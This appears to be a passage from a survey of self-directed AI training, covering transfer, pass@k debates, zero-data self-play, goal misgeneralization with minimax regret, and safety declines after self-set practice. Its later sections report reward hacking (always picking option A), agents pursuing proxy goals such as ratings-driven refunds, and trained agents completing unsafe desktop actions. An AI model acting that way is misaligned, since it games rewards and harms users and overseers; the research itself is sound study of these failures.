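All 12 scores outside the training environment fell. Household practice lowered the laboratory score more than Sokoban practice did, even though the household and the laboratory require similar actions. This counts against a simple version of Thorndike and Woodworth's theory, in which surface resemblance predicts transfer.

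Liu, Guan and colleagues instead point to how much text the agent must read at each step and how much planning a task needs. The text averaged 1,572 characters in the household and 3,114 in Sokoban, and they estimated planning from the number of steps agents took. Sokoban and the laboratory scored fairly high on both, and training in them harmed performance in the other environments least. With only four environments, many other properties would fit the ranking equally well, so they tested the effect of text length by adding irrelevant text to what the agent saw, such as a monitor in the household showing a shopping page. Combined success in the other environments was 6% to 43% higher than after training without the extra text.

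The extra text reduced the losses but rarely eliminated them. In 14 of 15 comparisons, success in the other environment was below its level before training. Explorer-Zero's agents practised on tasks they wrote themselves in two of these environments, and the reported tests covered only the environment where each agent had practised. Its large gains there don't rule out losses elsewhere.

An experiment from June 2026 had a very different result. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) trained a model to predict how an environment would respond to an agent's action, rather than to act. In the relevant test, reinforcement learning used only records from a computer terminal, and the model had to predict the output of each command. Its terminal score rose from 32.8 to 47.0. Scores also rose from 52.0 to 63.5 for software engineering tools, from 20.2 to 32.0 for web search, and from 53.5 to 58.5 for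 calls to other programs.

The Qwen Team concludes that the model learned general knowledge of how environments behave. This may be right, but the gains in the other three domains appeared within the first ten training steps, and terminal records contain little about what a search engine would return. A simpler explanation for part of the gain is that the model may have quickly learned what kind of prediction the grader rewarded and applied knowledge it already had.

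The team also found that training a model on prediction helped it act. After the model practiced single predictions without calling any tools, its score on Terminal-Bench rose from 33.3 to 39.6. Its score on BFCL, a function-calling test that the prediction training had not covered, rose from 62.3 to 71.3. The model learned the consequences of actions instead of being rewarded for one way of acting, which might explain why this practice did not have the drawbacks that Liu, Guan and colleagues found. This is speculation, because the two studies used different models and tests.

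### The same problems, two different models

Transfer also depends on which model is trained. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, with the same training settings. On 8 of the 14 tests outside mathematics, one model improved and the other got worse. Five of those eight tests are shown below.

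| Test | Qwen, before and after | Gemma, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 → 23.6 | 24.4 → 21.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |

The conclusion from this experiment depends on which model is tested. The Qwen results alone suggest that mathematics practice improves planning and science, while the Gemma results suggest the reverse.

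The models differ in training as well as family, since this Qwen was a base model and this Gemma was already instruction-tuned. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, Qwen's score rose from 11.8 to 53.6. Mathematics problems are very unlikely to have taught it to hold a conversation, so it had probably been failing at something basic, such as answering briefly. Base models have many more failures of this kind for training to fix than instruction-tuned models do.

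Absolute Zero, SPIRAL and R-Zero all report their main results on Qwen base models or close relatives, and the Llama models in Absolute Zero and SPIRAL gained much less. The gains on outside tasks may therefore be real without being a general property of self-practice. A better experiment would train the base and instruction-tuned versions of at least two model families on the same self-written tasks. If only the Qwen base model improved, its starting state would explain the gain.

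### More reliable, or able to do more?

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each try. Researchers use pass@k for its chance of succeeding at least once in k tries:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − chance per try)^k

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent try, its chance of solving it at least once in 64 tries is 1 − 0.95^64, or about 96%. If training raises the chance per try to 60%, anyone who asks only once is much more likely to get a correct solution, but the model could already solve the problem before training.

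Training can even reduce the range of problems a model can solve when given many tries. For example, a model might solve each of two test problems 5% of the time before training, then solve one 60% of the time and the other never. Its average score on a single try would rise from 5% to 30%, but its pass@64, the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 tries, would fall from 96% to 50%.

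Yue and colleagues found this pattern in 2025. They argued that training makes a model more likely to find correct lines of reasoning it could already produce, but does not teach it new ones.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues recount that other researchers improved models' mathematics with rewards that were random or even known to be wrong. Some achieved gains from a single training example, or without correct answers, by training the model to be more confident in its own. A random reward carries no information about which answers are right, so the gain must come from something the model could already do. These effects were often strong in Qwen models and much weaker in other families. An obvious control for a self-practice system built on Qwen is therefore a copy that attempts the same self-written tasks but receives random rewards.

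The main reply came from *ProRL*, a 2025 study cited by Cheng, Hao and colleagues. *ProRL* trained for much longer than usual and reported strategies that the base model did not produce even with extensive sampling, particularly in areas where the base model had started out badly.

Their own results fall between the two positions. On AIME, their 7-billion-parameter base model caught up with the trained version at 64 tries, as Yue and colleagues would predict, but their 32-billion-parameter base model never caught up in the range they tested. On zebra puzzles, where the solver works out from clues who lives in which house, training expanded what models of both sizes could solve. Sampling more varied answers from a trained model also recovered some of what it seemed to have lost, so a low pass@k can partly reflect how researchers sample the answers.

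### Where the dispute stands in 2026

Cheng, Huang and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 tries per problem. These are their results for Qwen, before and after mathematics training, in percent:

| Test | One try | 1,024 tries |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0 → 87.1 | 97.8 → 96.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 → 33.5 | 90.0 → 83.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 → 24.0 | 76.7 → 83.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 36.7 → 46.0 | 100.0 → 97.5 |
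| BoxNet (a planning puzzle) | 3.8 → 9.9 | 34.0 → 51.0 |

Single-try scores rose on every test, while reach shrank on some and grew on others. But several of the figures for 1,024 tries are close to meaningless. GPQA offers four choices per question, so random guessing would get 99% of the questions right at least once in 16 tries. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. The loss on AIME 2024 and the gain on AIME 2025 are also only two problems each.

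BoxNet is more informative because the model did so badly on it before training. The result fits the claim that training helps models solve new problems mainly where the base model rarely succeeds. But failing 1,024 tries does not prove that the base model lacked the ability. A model that solves a problem once in 5,000 tries would still fail all 1,024 about four times in five.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues also looked at how the models reached their answers. Each model answered 240 questions 16 times, and another language model sorted the answers by strategy. Training reduced the average number of strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of those strategies may be new, but a strategy that the base model uses in 5% of its answers would be missing from a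 set of 16 answers 44% of the time.

Their mathematical model explains how training could produce all these results without adding a strategy. In its idealised limit, training keeps only the strategies that the practice problems support most, and these keep their relative shares:

new share = old share / combined old share of the strategies that remain

Suppose a model uses algebra on 60% of its tries, systematic search on 35% and a diagram on 5%. If practice favours search and diagrams until algebra disappears, search rises to 87.5% and diagrams to 12.5%. The model is then more than twice as likely to choose the right approach on an outside problem that only a diagram can solve, but it has no chance of doing so on one that needs algebra. Real training stops well short of this limit, but the example shows why the same practice could change two models with different starting habits in opposite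 directions.

So there may be no general answer to whether reinforcement learning adds ability. It depends on the task, the base model and the number of tries, and with enough tries there is no clear difference between a very rare ability and a missing one. The same uncertainty applies to self-written practice. After training with GASP, a model solved some programming problems that it had earlier failed 100 times in a row. That is encouraging, but a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try will fail 100 times in a row more than a third of the time.

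### Two models that start from nothing

A cleaner way to rule out old abilities is to start with a model that has none. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) began with two small networks that had random weights and never trained on human data. The generator writes programs, and the learner tries to predict what they print, one byte at a time. (A byte is a number from 0 to 255, and computers store text, pictures and sound as sequences of bytes.)

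The programs use a language with eight one-character instructions, such as "add one to this cell" and "repeat", plus ten shortcuts for common combinations. Any string of these characters runs, so the generator cannot make a syntax error. In principle, the language can express any computation.

Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding the generator for output that the learner found hard to predict. But a program can make its output as hard as it likes by printing random bytes, which is the coin-toss problem again. They settled on a reward based on direction:

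reward = size of the overlap between (the change this output would make to the learner) and (the learner's overall change since halfway through its training so far)

Random bytes push the learner in a different direction each time, so their effects should largely cancel over time. A reusable pattern keeps pushing it the same way. CompassPlay and Socratic-SWE also reward pushes in a particular direction, but they take that direction from problems supplied by people, while here it comes from the learner's own history.

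The scores below show how well learners with about a million parameters predicted several kinds of real data. They are in bits per byte, where lower is better and a learner that assigns every byte equal probability scores 8. For the middle column, the researchers shuffled the rewards among the programs so that the generator received no useful guidance.

| Data | Random programs | Self-play, shuffled rewards | Self-play |
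|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 7.75 | 5.96 | 5.34 |
| Source code in C | 7.92 | 4.79 | 4.16 |
| Melodies | 7.09 | 3.26 | 2.20 |
| Small photographs | 7.83 | 7.14 | 5.96 |
| Human DNA | 3.02 | 2.50 | 2.29 |
| Random bytes | 8.02 | 8.02 | 8.02 |

Self-play improved prediction of every kind of real data and, as expected, made no difference on random bytes. This is far transfer, and elicitation cannot explain it, because the networks started with random weights and had no earlier knowledge to elicit.

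The shuffled version achieved about three quarters of the full version's improvement over random programs on web text, and a little over a third on photographs. So much of the improvement evidently comes from something other than choosing tasks well, perhaps from replaying old programs or making small mutations to them. Likewise, rewarding the proposer added little in Absolute Zero.

The generator's programs did become better training data, however. Cowsik and colleagues trained fresh learners on programs collected up to different points in the run, and those that received later programs predicted real text, sound and images better. By round 512, the generator had written programs that print Fibonacci numbers and cubic sequences, neither of which the researchers found in 164 million random programs. The run showed no sign of the curriculum collapse that stopped R-Zero.

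To compare self-play with ordinary pretraining, Cowsik and colleagues measured how fast errors fall as computing increases:

loss = floor + constant / computing^b

For web text, b was 0.123, so ten times the computing removes about a quarter of the loss above the floor. Published values for models trained on real text range from 0.048 to 0.099, or about 10% to 20%. For C code, self-play was slower, at 0.116 against 0.17. Despite these similar rates, self-play does not replace training on real text, because the floor is higher without real data. No amount of computing will reveal how English spells "Wednesday" or what happened in 1066. The loss on text, 5.34 bits per byte, is worse than a table of English character frequencies would achieve.

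People can also design practice that works better than self-play for a particular purpose. Learners trained on random grammars, whose nested structure suits language, did better than self-play learners on text and code but worse on images, music and speech.

Self-play may be most useful in practice as preparation for training on real data. Cowsik and colleagues continued training a 24-million-parameter self-play learner on real data. It needed 35% less audio and 28% less image data to finish training than a network starting from random weights. The difference in quality had narrowed considerably by the end, and these figures exclude the computing used for self-play.

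The experiment's main limitation is scale. No network had more than 25 million parameters, less than a hundredth of the size of the models in most of the other experiments. The learner could pick up simple rules from examples, such as reversing a string or adding two numbers, but these are much simpler than mathematics word problems. A smaller limitation is that Cowsik and colleagues chose the training settings partly by how well the learner predicted web text and DNA, so those two results are not completely independent of human data, although neither network trained on either kind of data.

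## How the choice of practice levels decides which goal is learned: the mouse and the cheese

An agent can carry its skill over to a new task but use it to pursue the wrong goal. For example, it might cross an unfamiliar maze without a wrong turn but stop somewhere its designers didn't intend. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a proxy goal that earned about as much reward during practice as the intended one.

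Practice tasks help determine which goal an agent learns, so a program that chooses the tasks can influence goals as well as skill. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a simulated mouse that earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. The cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner of the maze, so going to the corner earns almost as much reward as going to the cheese.

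### Earlier demonstrations

The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent runs from left to right past enemies and obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin, the only source of reward, was always at the right end. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. When they made the end wall passable, the agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 trials, so "move right" describes its goal better than "go to the wall".

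The reward was correct throughout, but in every training level the agent got the same reward for pursuing either goal. The goal it learned therefore depended on which feature its network picked up most easily. Another agent practised reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to follow colour more than shape.

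Sometimes a little variety is enough to prevent this. When Langosco, Koch and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of each level taught an agent to collect them anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with cheese near one corner, it kept relying on location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region. In all these experiments, people chose how much the levels varied.

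### Regret and the two theorems

A level is one maze, with its walls, the mouse's starting point and the position of the cheese. Ordinary training draws levels at random from a fixed mix and optimizes the agent's average return, which is the total reward it collects in a level, with later rewards counting slightly less. The alternative, which Bauer and colleagues tried with AdA, is to pick levels with high regret, which is the best achievable return minus the return the agent obtained.

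Regret is low on levels the agent has mastered. It is also low on impossible levels, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains, because even the best policy fails there. It is high on levels where the agent does badly but could do well. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) set up a contest in which a level designer tries to maximise regret and the agent tries to minimise it. An agent achieves minimax regret when its highest regret on any level is as low as possible.

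Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove one theorem about each kind of training. Call a level "separating" if an agent can pursue the proxy goal perfectly there and still lose more than some amount C of the intended reward. Let α be the share of separating levels in training and β their share in deployment, when the agent is in use. Real training rarely finds the best policy, so suppose that it may settle for any policy within a tolerance ε of the best. With returns scaled from 0 to 1, the theorem about average return is:

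if α ≤ ε, some policy that training may settle for pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment, with return < best return − β × C

The theorem about minimax regret is:

if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its return in deployment ≥ best return − ε

The share α does not appear in the regret theorem, because a chooser can pick separating levels however rare they are.

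In the first proof, a proxy-seeker loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 on separating ones, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance. In the second, for minimax regret, the chooser could have picked any of the deployment levels, so average regret on them cannot exceed the worst case. The theorem also assumes that the agent can see the whole level. Some policy could then be optimal on every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero.

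Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels, and a mouse passes training if its average score is within 2% of the maximum. A mouse that always goes to the corner, scoring 1 if the cheese is there and 0 if it isn't, averages 0.99 and passes. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90% of deployment mazes, the mouse's average drops to 0.10.

A chooser that looks for high regret would find none on the corner levels and a regret of 1 on the others, so it would pick only the others, and the corner-seeker's shortfall would jump from 0.01 to 1. Even a much weaker chooser could expose the corner-seeker, since the shortfall exceeds the tolerance as soon as separating levels make up more than 2% of practice. The chooser only has to detect where the mouse does worse than it could, so its designers don't need to suspect a problem with corners.

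An imperfect chooser weakens the guarantee by the size of its error. If the levels it picks always come within 0.10 of the worst-case regret, the largest shortfall the guarantee allows in this example rises from 0.02 to 0.12. The theorem about average return shows only that training *may* settle on the wrong goal. If the network happened to learn to seek cheese more easily than corners, it would be safe, so experiments are needed to tell how serious the danger is in practice.

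### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three worlds on 13-by-13 grids with randomly placed walls. They varied the share of separating levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried none and all. They then tested the agents on separating levels.

| World | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share of separating levels that random practice needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
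| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

In the second world, the cheese normally sits on the dish, and reaching either one ends the attempt. In the third, opening a chest uses up a key. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key makes sense. Separating levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent that tries to collect every key wastes time.

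Below these shares, agents trained on random levels still did well on ordinary levels. On separating levels they went to the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use, so they had kept their skill and used it to pursue the proxy goal.

The thresholds depend on the set-up. In the dish world, the researchers gave the agent six copies of the dish's position and only one of the cheese's, to make the dish easier to learn. When they gave it one copy of each, random practice still worked fairly well even when separating levels were very rare.

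They compared random practice with two regret-based curricula that Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, presents as ways to make agents more capable in unfamiliar levels. Prioritized level replay generates random levels, lets the agent try them without learning, and stores those with the highest regret. The agent then trains only on stored levels. ACCEL does the same but also edits stored levels, for instance by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, and keeps the edited versions that have high regret. In the main experiments, edits could create new separating levels only from existing ones.

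Calculating regret requires the best achievable return on a level. The researchers tried computing it exactly with a path-finding algorithm, which is possible in a small maze but not for most real tasks. They also tried estimating it with the highest return the agent had achieved on that level.

With 1% separating levels in the corner world, both curricula taught the mouse to go to the cheese, whichever way regret was calculated. ACCEL with exact regret still worked in all three worlds at every share of separating levels above zero, down to 1 in 100,000. Prioritized replay with the best-so-far estimate was generally the least robust of the regret-based methods, and all of them became less reliable as separating levels became rarer. Maps of the corner world also showed positions where a trained mouse still tended to miss the cheese.

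The regret-based runs took nearly twice as long, because trying out levels takes time even when the agent doesn't learn from them. Training longer on random levels was not an adequate substitute, at least in the dish world. It gradually corrected the goal when 0.1% of levels were separating levels. At lower shares, agents trained on random levels for 1.5 billion steps were still less robust than agents trained with most regret-based methods for 200 million.

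If none of the training levels separate the goals, a chooser that can only select or copy levels cannot provide one that does. But when Abdel Sadek and colleagues let ACCEL's edits move the cheese freely, the mouse learned the right goal even then. This favours agents that write their own tasks, since they may produce situations that separate the goals when nobody has supplied any. The task-writer must vary the right feature, though, and self-written tasks often become narrower over time.

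### Choosers that make things worse

In the keys-and-chests world, ACCEL with the best-so-far estimate did worse than random practice. Suppose an agent could open three chests in a separating level but always opens one, because it spends its time on keys. Its true regret is two chests, but the best-so-far estimate is zero because the agent has never beaten its usual result, so the chooser doesn't select the level. In an ordinary level with chests everywhere, the agent may once have opened three by luck while averaging two, so that level appears to have more regret. These numbers are invented to illustrate the researchers' explanation that high returns rarely happen by chance where chests are scarce. ACCEL's flexibility seems to have hurt because it let a misleading estimate determine more of the practice.

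This resembles how self-play failed to correct KataGo's misjudgment of large rings. The chooser estimates what is possible from what the learner has already done, so when a habit prevents the learner from succeeding, the chooser gets no evidence that success was possible.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, found a related weakness in simulated robot navigation. Two widely used estimates of regret tended to track the agent's success rate, so much of its practice went to levels it had already mastered. Choosing levels by regret worked well where the researchers could calculate it exactly. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, report that current estimates still fail to identify challenging levels, and propose one that does better.

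A chooser that picks the levels with the lowest return can also end up selecting impossible levels instead of ones that help the agent practise its weaknesses. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this method in the corner world, about 80% of the stored mazes had cheese that the mouse could not reach for most mixes of levels, compared with about 18% of randomly generated ordinary levels. The agents failed even on ordinary levels, probably because they almost never received a reward to learn from.

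Choosing levels by regret can fail even when regret is measured exactly, if the agent cannot see everything. If cheese is behind one of two closed doors and there is time to open only one, a policy that knew the right door would score 1, but a mouse that must guess averages 0.5. Its regret therefore stays at 0.5 however long it trains. A method that picks the levels with the highest regret would choose this level over one where the mouse has a regret of 0.4 that training could reduce. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that learning can stall for this reason and introduces a method that keeps improving performance on the other levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove only a weaker guarantee for agents with a partial view.

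### Choosing by solve rate

Proposers in language-model systems usually earn rewards based on solve rate rather than regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test choosing levels this way, and they note that nobody had studied how it affects goal misgeneralization. No later study appears to have done so either, but the reward formulas suggest where it might work or fail. The table applies them to a corner-seeking mouse that earns 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise, where p is the mouse's current solve rate.

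| Level | p | True regret | Best-so-far estimate | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere, never reached | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere, reached once long ago | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere, reached one time in ten | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Cheese walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the mouse sometimes runs into the cheese on its way to the corner, a solve-rate chooser would favour those levels over ones it has mastered, and practice could correct the goal. If the mouse never reaches the cheese, the solve rate is zero, just as it would be in a maze with no solution, so the chooser cannot tell which mazes expose the wrong goal. Absolute Zero's reward has the same limitation. The best-so-far estimate does slightly better because a single past success shows that the level is solvable.

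Picking such a level would not be enough if the agent failed every attempt, because it would still need a reason to try something different. The timing of practice may therefore matter. A solve-rate chooser would be most likely to work early on, while the mouse still wanders and occasionally finds the cheese.

Choosing levels by solve rate has a good record of improving ability. Rutherford and colleagues selected levels by p(1 − p), where p is the solve rate, and outperformed existing regret-based methods in four sets of environments, including tests on each agent's own worst levels. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopted the same score, partly because of these results. Better worst-case performance would probably include fewer failures from pursuing a proxy goal, but only if the test contains levels where the proxy and the intended goal require different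 behavior.

### A correct reward and reachable levels

The case for regret assumes that training can reach levels where the goals require different behavior, and that the reward on those levels is correct. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state both assumptions.

The assumption about the reward is the harder one to meet in self-directed practice. A program computes regret from whatever reward it has. Suppose a programming error rewarded the mouse for reaching the corner whenever the cheese was elsewhere. A mouse that correctly went to the cheese would then show high regret on those levels, and the chooser would keep selecting them until the mouse learned to go to the corner. Designers are also least likely to have checked the reward in rare situations. In a system like R-Zero, which can reward common mistakes, a chooser that selects levels for high regret would measure regret against those mistakes.

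Whether practice can include a task that separates two goals depends on what generates the tasks. A maze generator can put cheese on any square, but a language model that writes its own puzzles may never produce such a task. For example, if all its coding tasks come with complete tests, "pass the tests" and "make the program work" earn the same reward on every task, and no way of choosing among these tasks would distinguish the two goals.

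### The same ambiguity in language models

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) created a similar ambiguity with school mathematics. They turned word problems into multiple-choice questions and trained language models with the correct answer always at option A. Every reward was correct, but always choosing A earned as much as solving the problem. They then tested the models with the answers shuffled.

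A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters chose A 99% of the time and got about 26% of the questions right, roughly the same as guessing. It scored about 67% after training on the same questions with shuffled answers. Larger Qwen models mostly did not learn the shortcut of choosing A, but a Llama model with 8 billion parameters fell from 82% to 31%.

Some models could still do the mathematics but chose wrong options anyway. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters reached the right answer in its reasoning and then picked a wrong option on about 66% of questions, as judged by another model. A stricter check, based only on the last number in the reasoning, put the figure at 19%. The training may have encouraged this, because in its first stage the models gave only a letter, without any reasoning.

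Further practice with shuffled answers brought some models close to normal on mathematics. But on 50 general-knowledge questions, two of the three 1.5-billion-parameter runs still chose A about 84% of the time. The test is small, but it suggests that practice that corrects a goal on familiar tasks may leave it in place on others.

Practice that never separates two goals can also strengthen whichever one is already ahead. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, prove this for a simplified learner that switches between fixed behaviours. In their model, training changes the preference for each behaviour at this rate:

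change in preference = current share × (its reward − average reward)

For example, a mouse might head for the corner 30% of the time, head for the cheese 10% of the time and otherwise wander without reward. On levels with the cheese in the corner, heading for either earns a reward of 1, so the average reward is 0.4. The preference for the corner grows by 0.3 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.18 and the preference for the cheese by 0.1 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.06. The gap between the two preferences widens even though both goals earn the same reward on these levels.

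Barzdukas and colleagues also built a small language model to show how much the choice of practice tasks can matter. They first taught it two behaviours in equal proportion. One was to answer questions labelled A and refuse those labelled B, and the other was the reverse. Reinforcement learning on A questions alone then raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63% and cut accuracy on B questions from 40% to zero, although the questions differed only in their labels. The researchers designed the model to fail this way, so the result shows that training can select for such a behaviour but doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary models.

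Early practice may matter most. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes. Most of the agents were then trained to reach a second object. When the agents were later offered pairs of objects, many of which they had never seen, preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that were no longer rewarded. If the two target objects shared a feature, agents came to value it more and learned less about the new feature, so reversing the training order could change their final preferences.

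A self-set curriculum is also a sequence, and it often starts with easy tasks that an agent could complete equally well by pursuing any of many goals. If Brown and Young's result extends to such curricula, an agent that finds levels where those goals lead to different behavior only late in training may have to overcome a preference that its earlier choices helped to form.

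## Safety behaviour before and after self-set training

During Absolute Zero's training, the Llama model wrote a line about outsmarting machines and "less intelligent humans", then continued, "This is for the brains behind the future". Zhao and colleagues mention several such passages and quote this one. Small models sometimes write nonsense, and the line might also be harmless in context. The proposer had to write puzzles that the solver would struggle with, and its prompt compared them to an IQ test. If the model wrote the line as the proposer, it may only have been describing a hard puzzle.

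### Refusals before and after practice

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, gave the same harmful requests to four Absolute Zero models and to the Qwen models they started from. Three of the test sets, HarmBench (400 requests), HEx-PHI (300) and SALAD-Bench (about 21,000), cover many kinds of harmful requests. For these, the table gives the percentage of replies that another language model judged safe. The last column gives the percentage of RedCode-Gen's 160 requests for malicious software that each model clearly refused.

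| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B base | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| Qwen 14B base | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Qwen 7B coder | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen 14B coder | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

All 14 scores fell. Some of the smaller declines could be due to chance, such as the 7B base model's on HarmBench, which amounts to 18 requests. But SALAD-Bench is so large that chance cannot explain drops of 6 to 9 points, and the 7B coder model went from refusing 50 requests for malware to refusing one.

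Shao and colleagues also ran Absolute Zero's training themselves for 200 steps on the two 7B models, repeating the HarmBench test every ten steps. Safety trended downwards in both models. They call this a gradual erosion, but the smoothed curves they drew through the scores would blur any sudden drop.

Shao and colleagues found similar changes in SEAgent, which learns to operate desktop programs. A second model writes its practice tasks and makes them harder as SEAgent improves. They tested SEAgent on 140 risky situations from a benchmark called RiOSWorld. After training, the share in which it completed an unsafe action rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. For phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, the share rose from 18.2% to 71.4%. The trained agent also carried out instructions of a kind that the original had refused. For example, when a user wanted to frighten people on social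 media by hiding a horrific picture in an ordinary video, it opened an image editor and started work.

The ten categories average only 14 cases each, so the figures for individual categories are rough. In one category, CAPTCHAs (the tests websites use to keep out bots), unsafe actions fell from 44.4% to 12.5%. Shao and colleagues overstate their own figure when they write that the agent completely lost its caution about phishing. The overall increase in unsafe actions is still unlikely to be due to chance.

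### What the falling scores measure

Shao and colleagues interpret these results as damage to the models' safety training. This is doubtful for Absolute Zero, because its Qwen models had not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful ones. Any refusals they made presumably came from their pretraining text.

A base model can also count as safe because it rambles or misunderstands the request. Absolute Zero's training teaches the model to work through whatever task it receives and give a usable answer. This probably accounts for part of its gain in mathematics, and it would also make the model more useful to someone with a harmful request. The RedCode-Gen results are harder to explain this way, since only clear refusals counted as safe there. Training on writing programs may instead have made the model very likely to comply with requests for code.

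Greater competence may also explain part of SEAgent's result, since an agent that rarely completes tasks will rarely complete harmful ones. Its success rate on ordinary tasks rose from 4.4% to 31.8% in a word processor and from 13.0% to 40.5% in a code editor. However, Shao and colleagues had GPT-4o judge separately whether the agent intended to do something unsafe, and that measure also worsened in most categories.

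AgentGen is the clearest case of damage to safety training. It started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. After training on planning tasks in environments generated by language models, it scored lower on a 2,000-case safety test for agents.

Ordinary training can have the same effect. Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning a safety-trained model on harmless examples weakens its refusals, even when nobody intends it to. Shao and colleagues see their findings as an extension of that work. When they inspected Absolute Zero's self-written puzzles, they found only harmless coding tasks, so the model had not learned from harmful examples.

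Training a fresh copy of the 7B coder model to imitate the model's correct puzzle solutions lowered its HarmBench safety score from 70.5 to 52.25. The original reinforcement learning had lowered it to 63.5. The score therefore fell more than twice as far with supervised fine-tuning as with self-play, although both used the same harmless material.

This comparison changes the training method but not the source of the tasks, since both copies learned from self-written puzzles. To find out whether self-direction matters, researchers would have to run the same reinforcement learning on similar puzzles that people wrote. Shao and colleagues' experiments do not include this test. They show that self-set practice can make a model comply with more harmful requests, but not that it does so more than other training.

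Shao and colleagues argue that self-directed training still poses a special problem, because developers have less control over the data and cannot easily mix in safety examples. To restore safety after self-training, they trained the 7B base version of Absolute Zero on 1,000 pairs of safer and less safe answers. Its HarmBench score rose from 59.5 to 62.75, compared with 64.0 originally. They call this insufficient, but the remaining gap is five requests out of 400. Better reasons for doubt are that they report the repair for only one model on one test, and that it needs examples from outside the self-training loop.

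### Losing a restraint or gaining an aim

A model that stops refusing harmful requests has lost a restraint, but it hasn't necessarily acquired a new aim. In HarmBench, the harmful aim belongs to the person making the request, and clicking on a phishing link is more like carelessness than malice. Signs of a new aim would include harm that nobody asked for, or pursuit of the same result across tasks that call for different ones. The distinction matters for repair because some extra safety training may restore lost refusals, but a model with its own aim might behave well in tests and still pursue that aim elsewhere.

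Shao and colleagues come closest to showing an agent developing a new aim, though their experiment involved no training. They simulated a customer-service agent that kept a record of past conversations and customer ratings. Its behaviour was stable for about the first 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund request, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as the way to earn high ratings. In a related test, the agent issued a refund to a customer who had only asked about the exchange policy. This resembles goal misgeneralization, with high ratings as the proxy goal.

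A test of how easily other models fall into this pattern used 40 cases in which a bad shortcut had a history of good ratings. In one medical case, an agent with such a history reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an unsafe response in 39 cases and GPT-5 in 14. Without the history, no model gave an unsafe response in any case. People designed the histories to tempt the models, so these numbers measure susceptibility, not how often an agent would mislead itself this way.

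### Experience kept in notes

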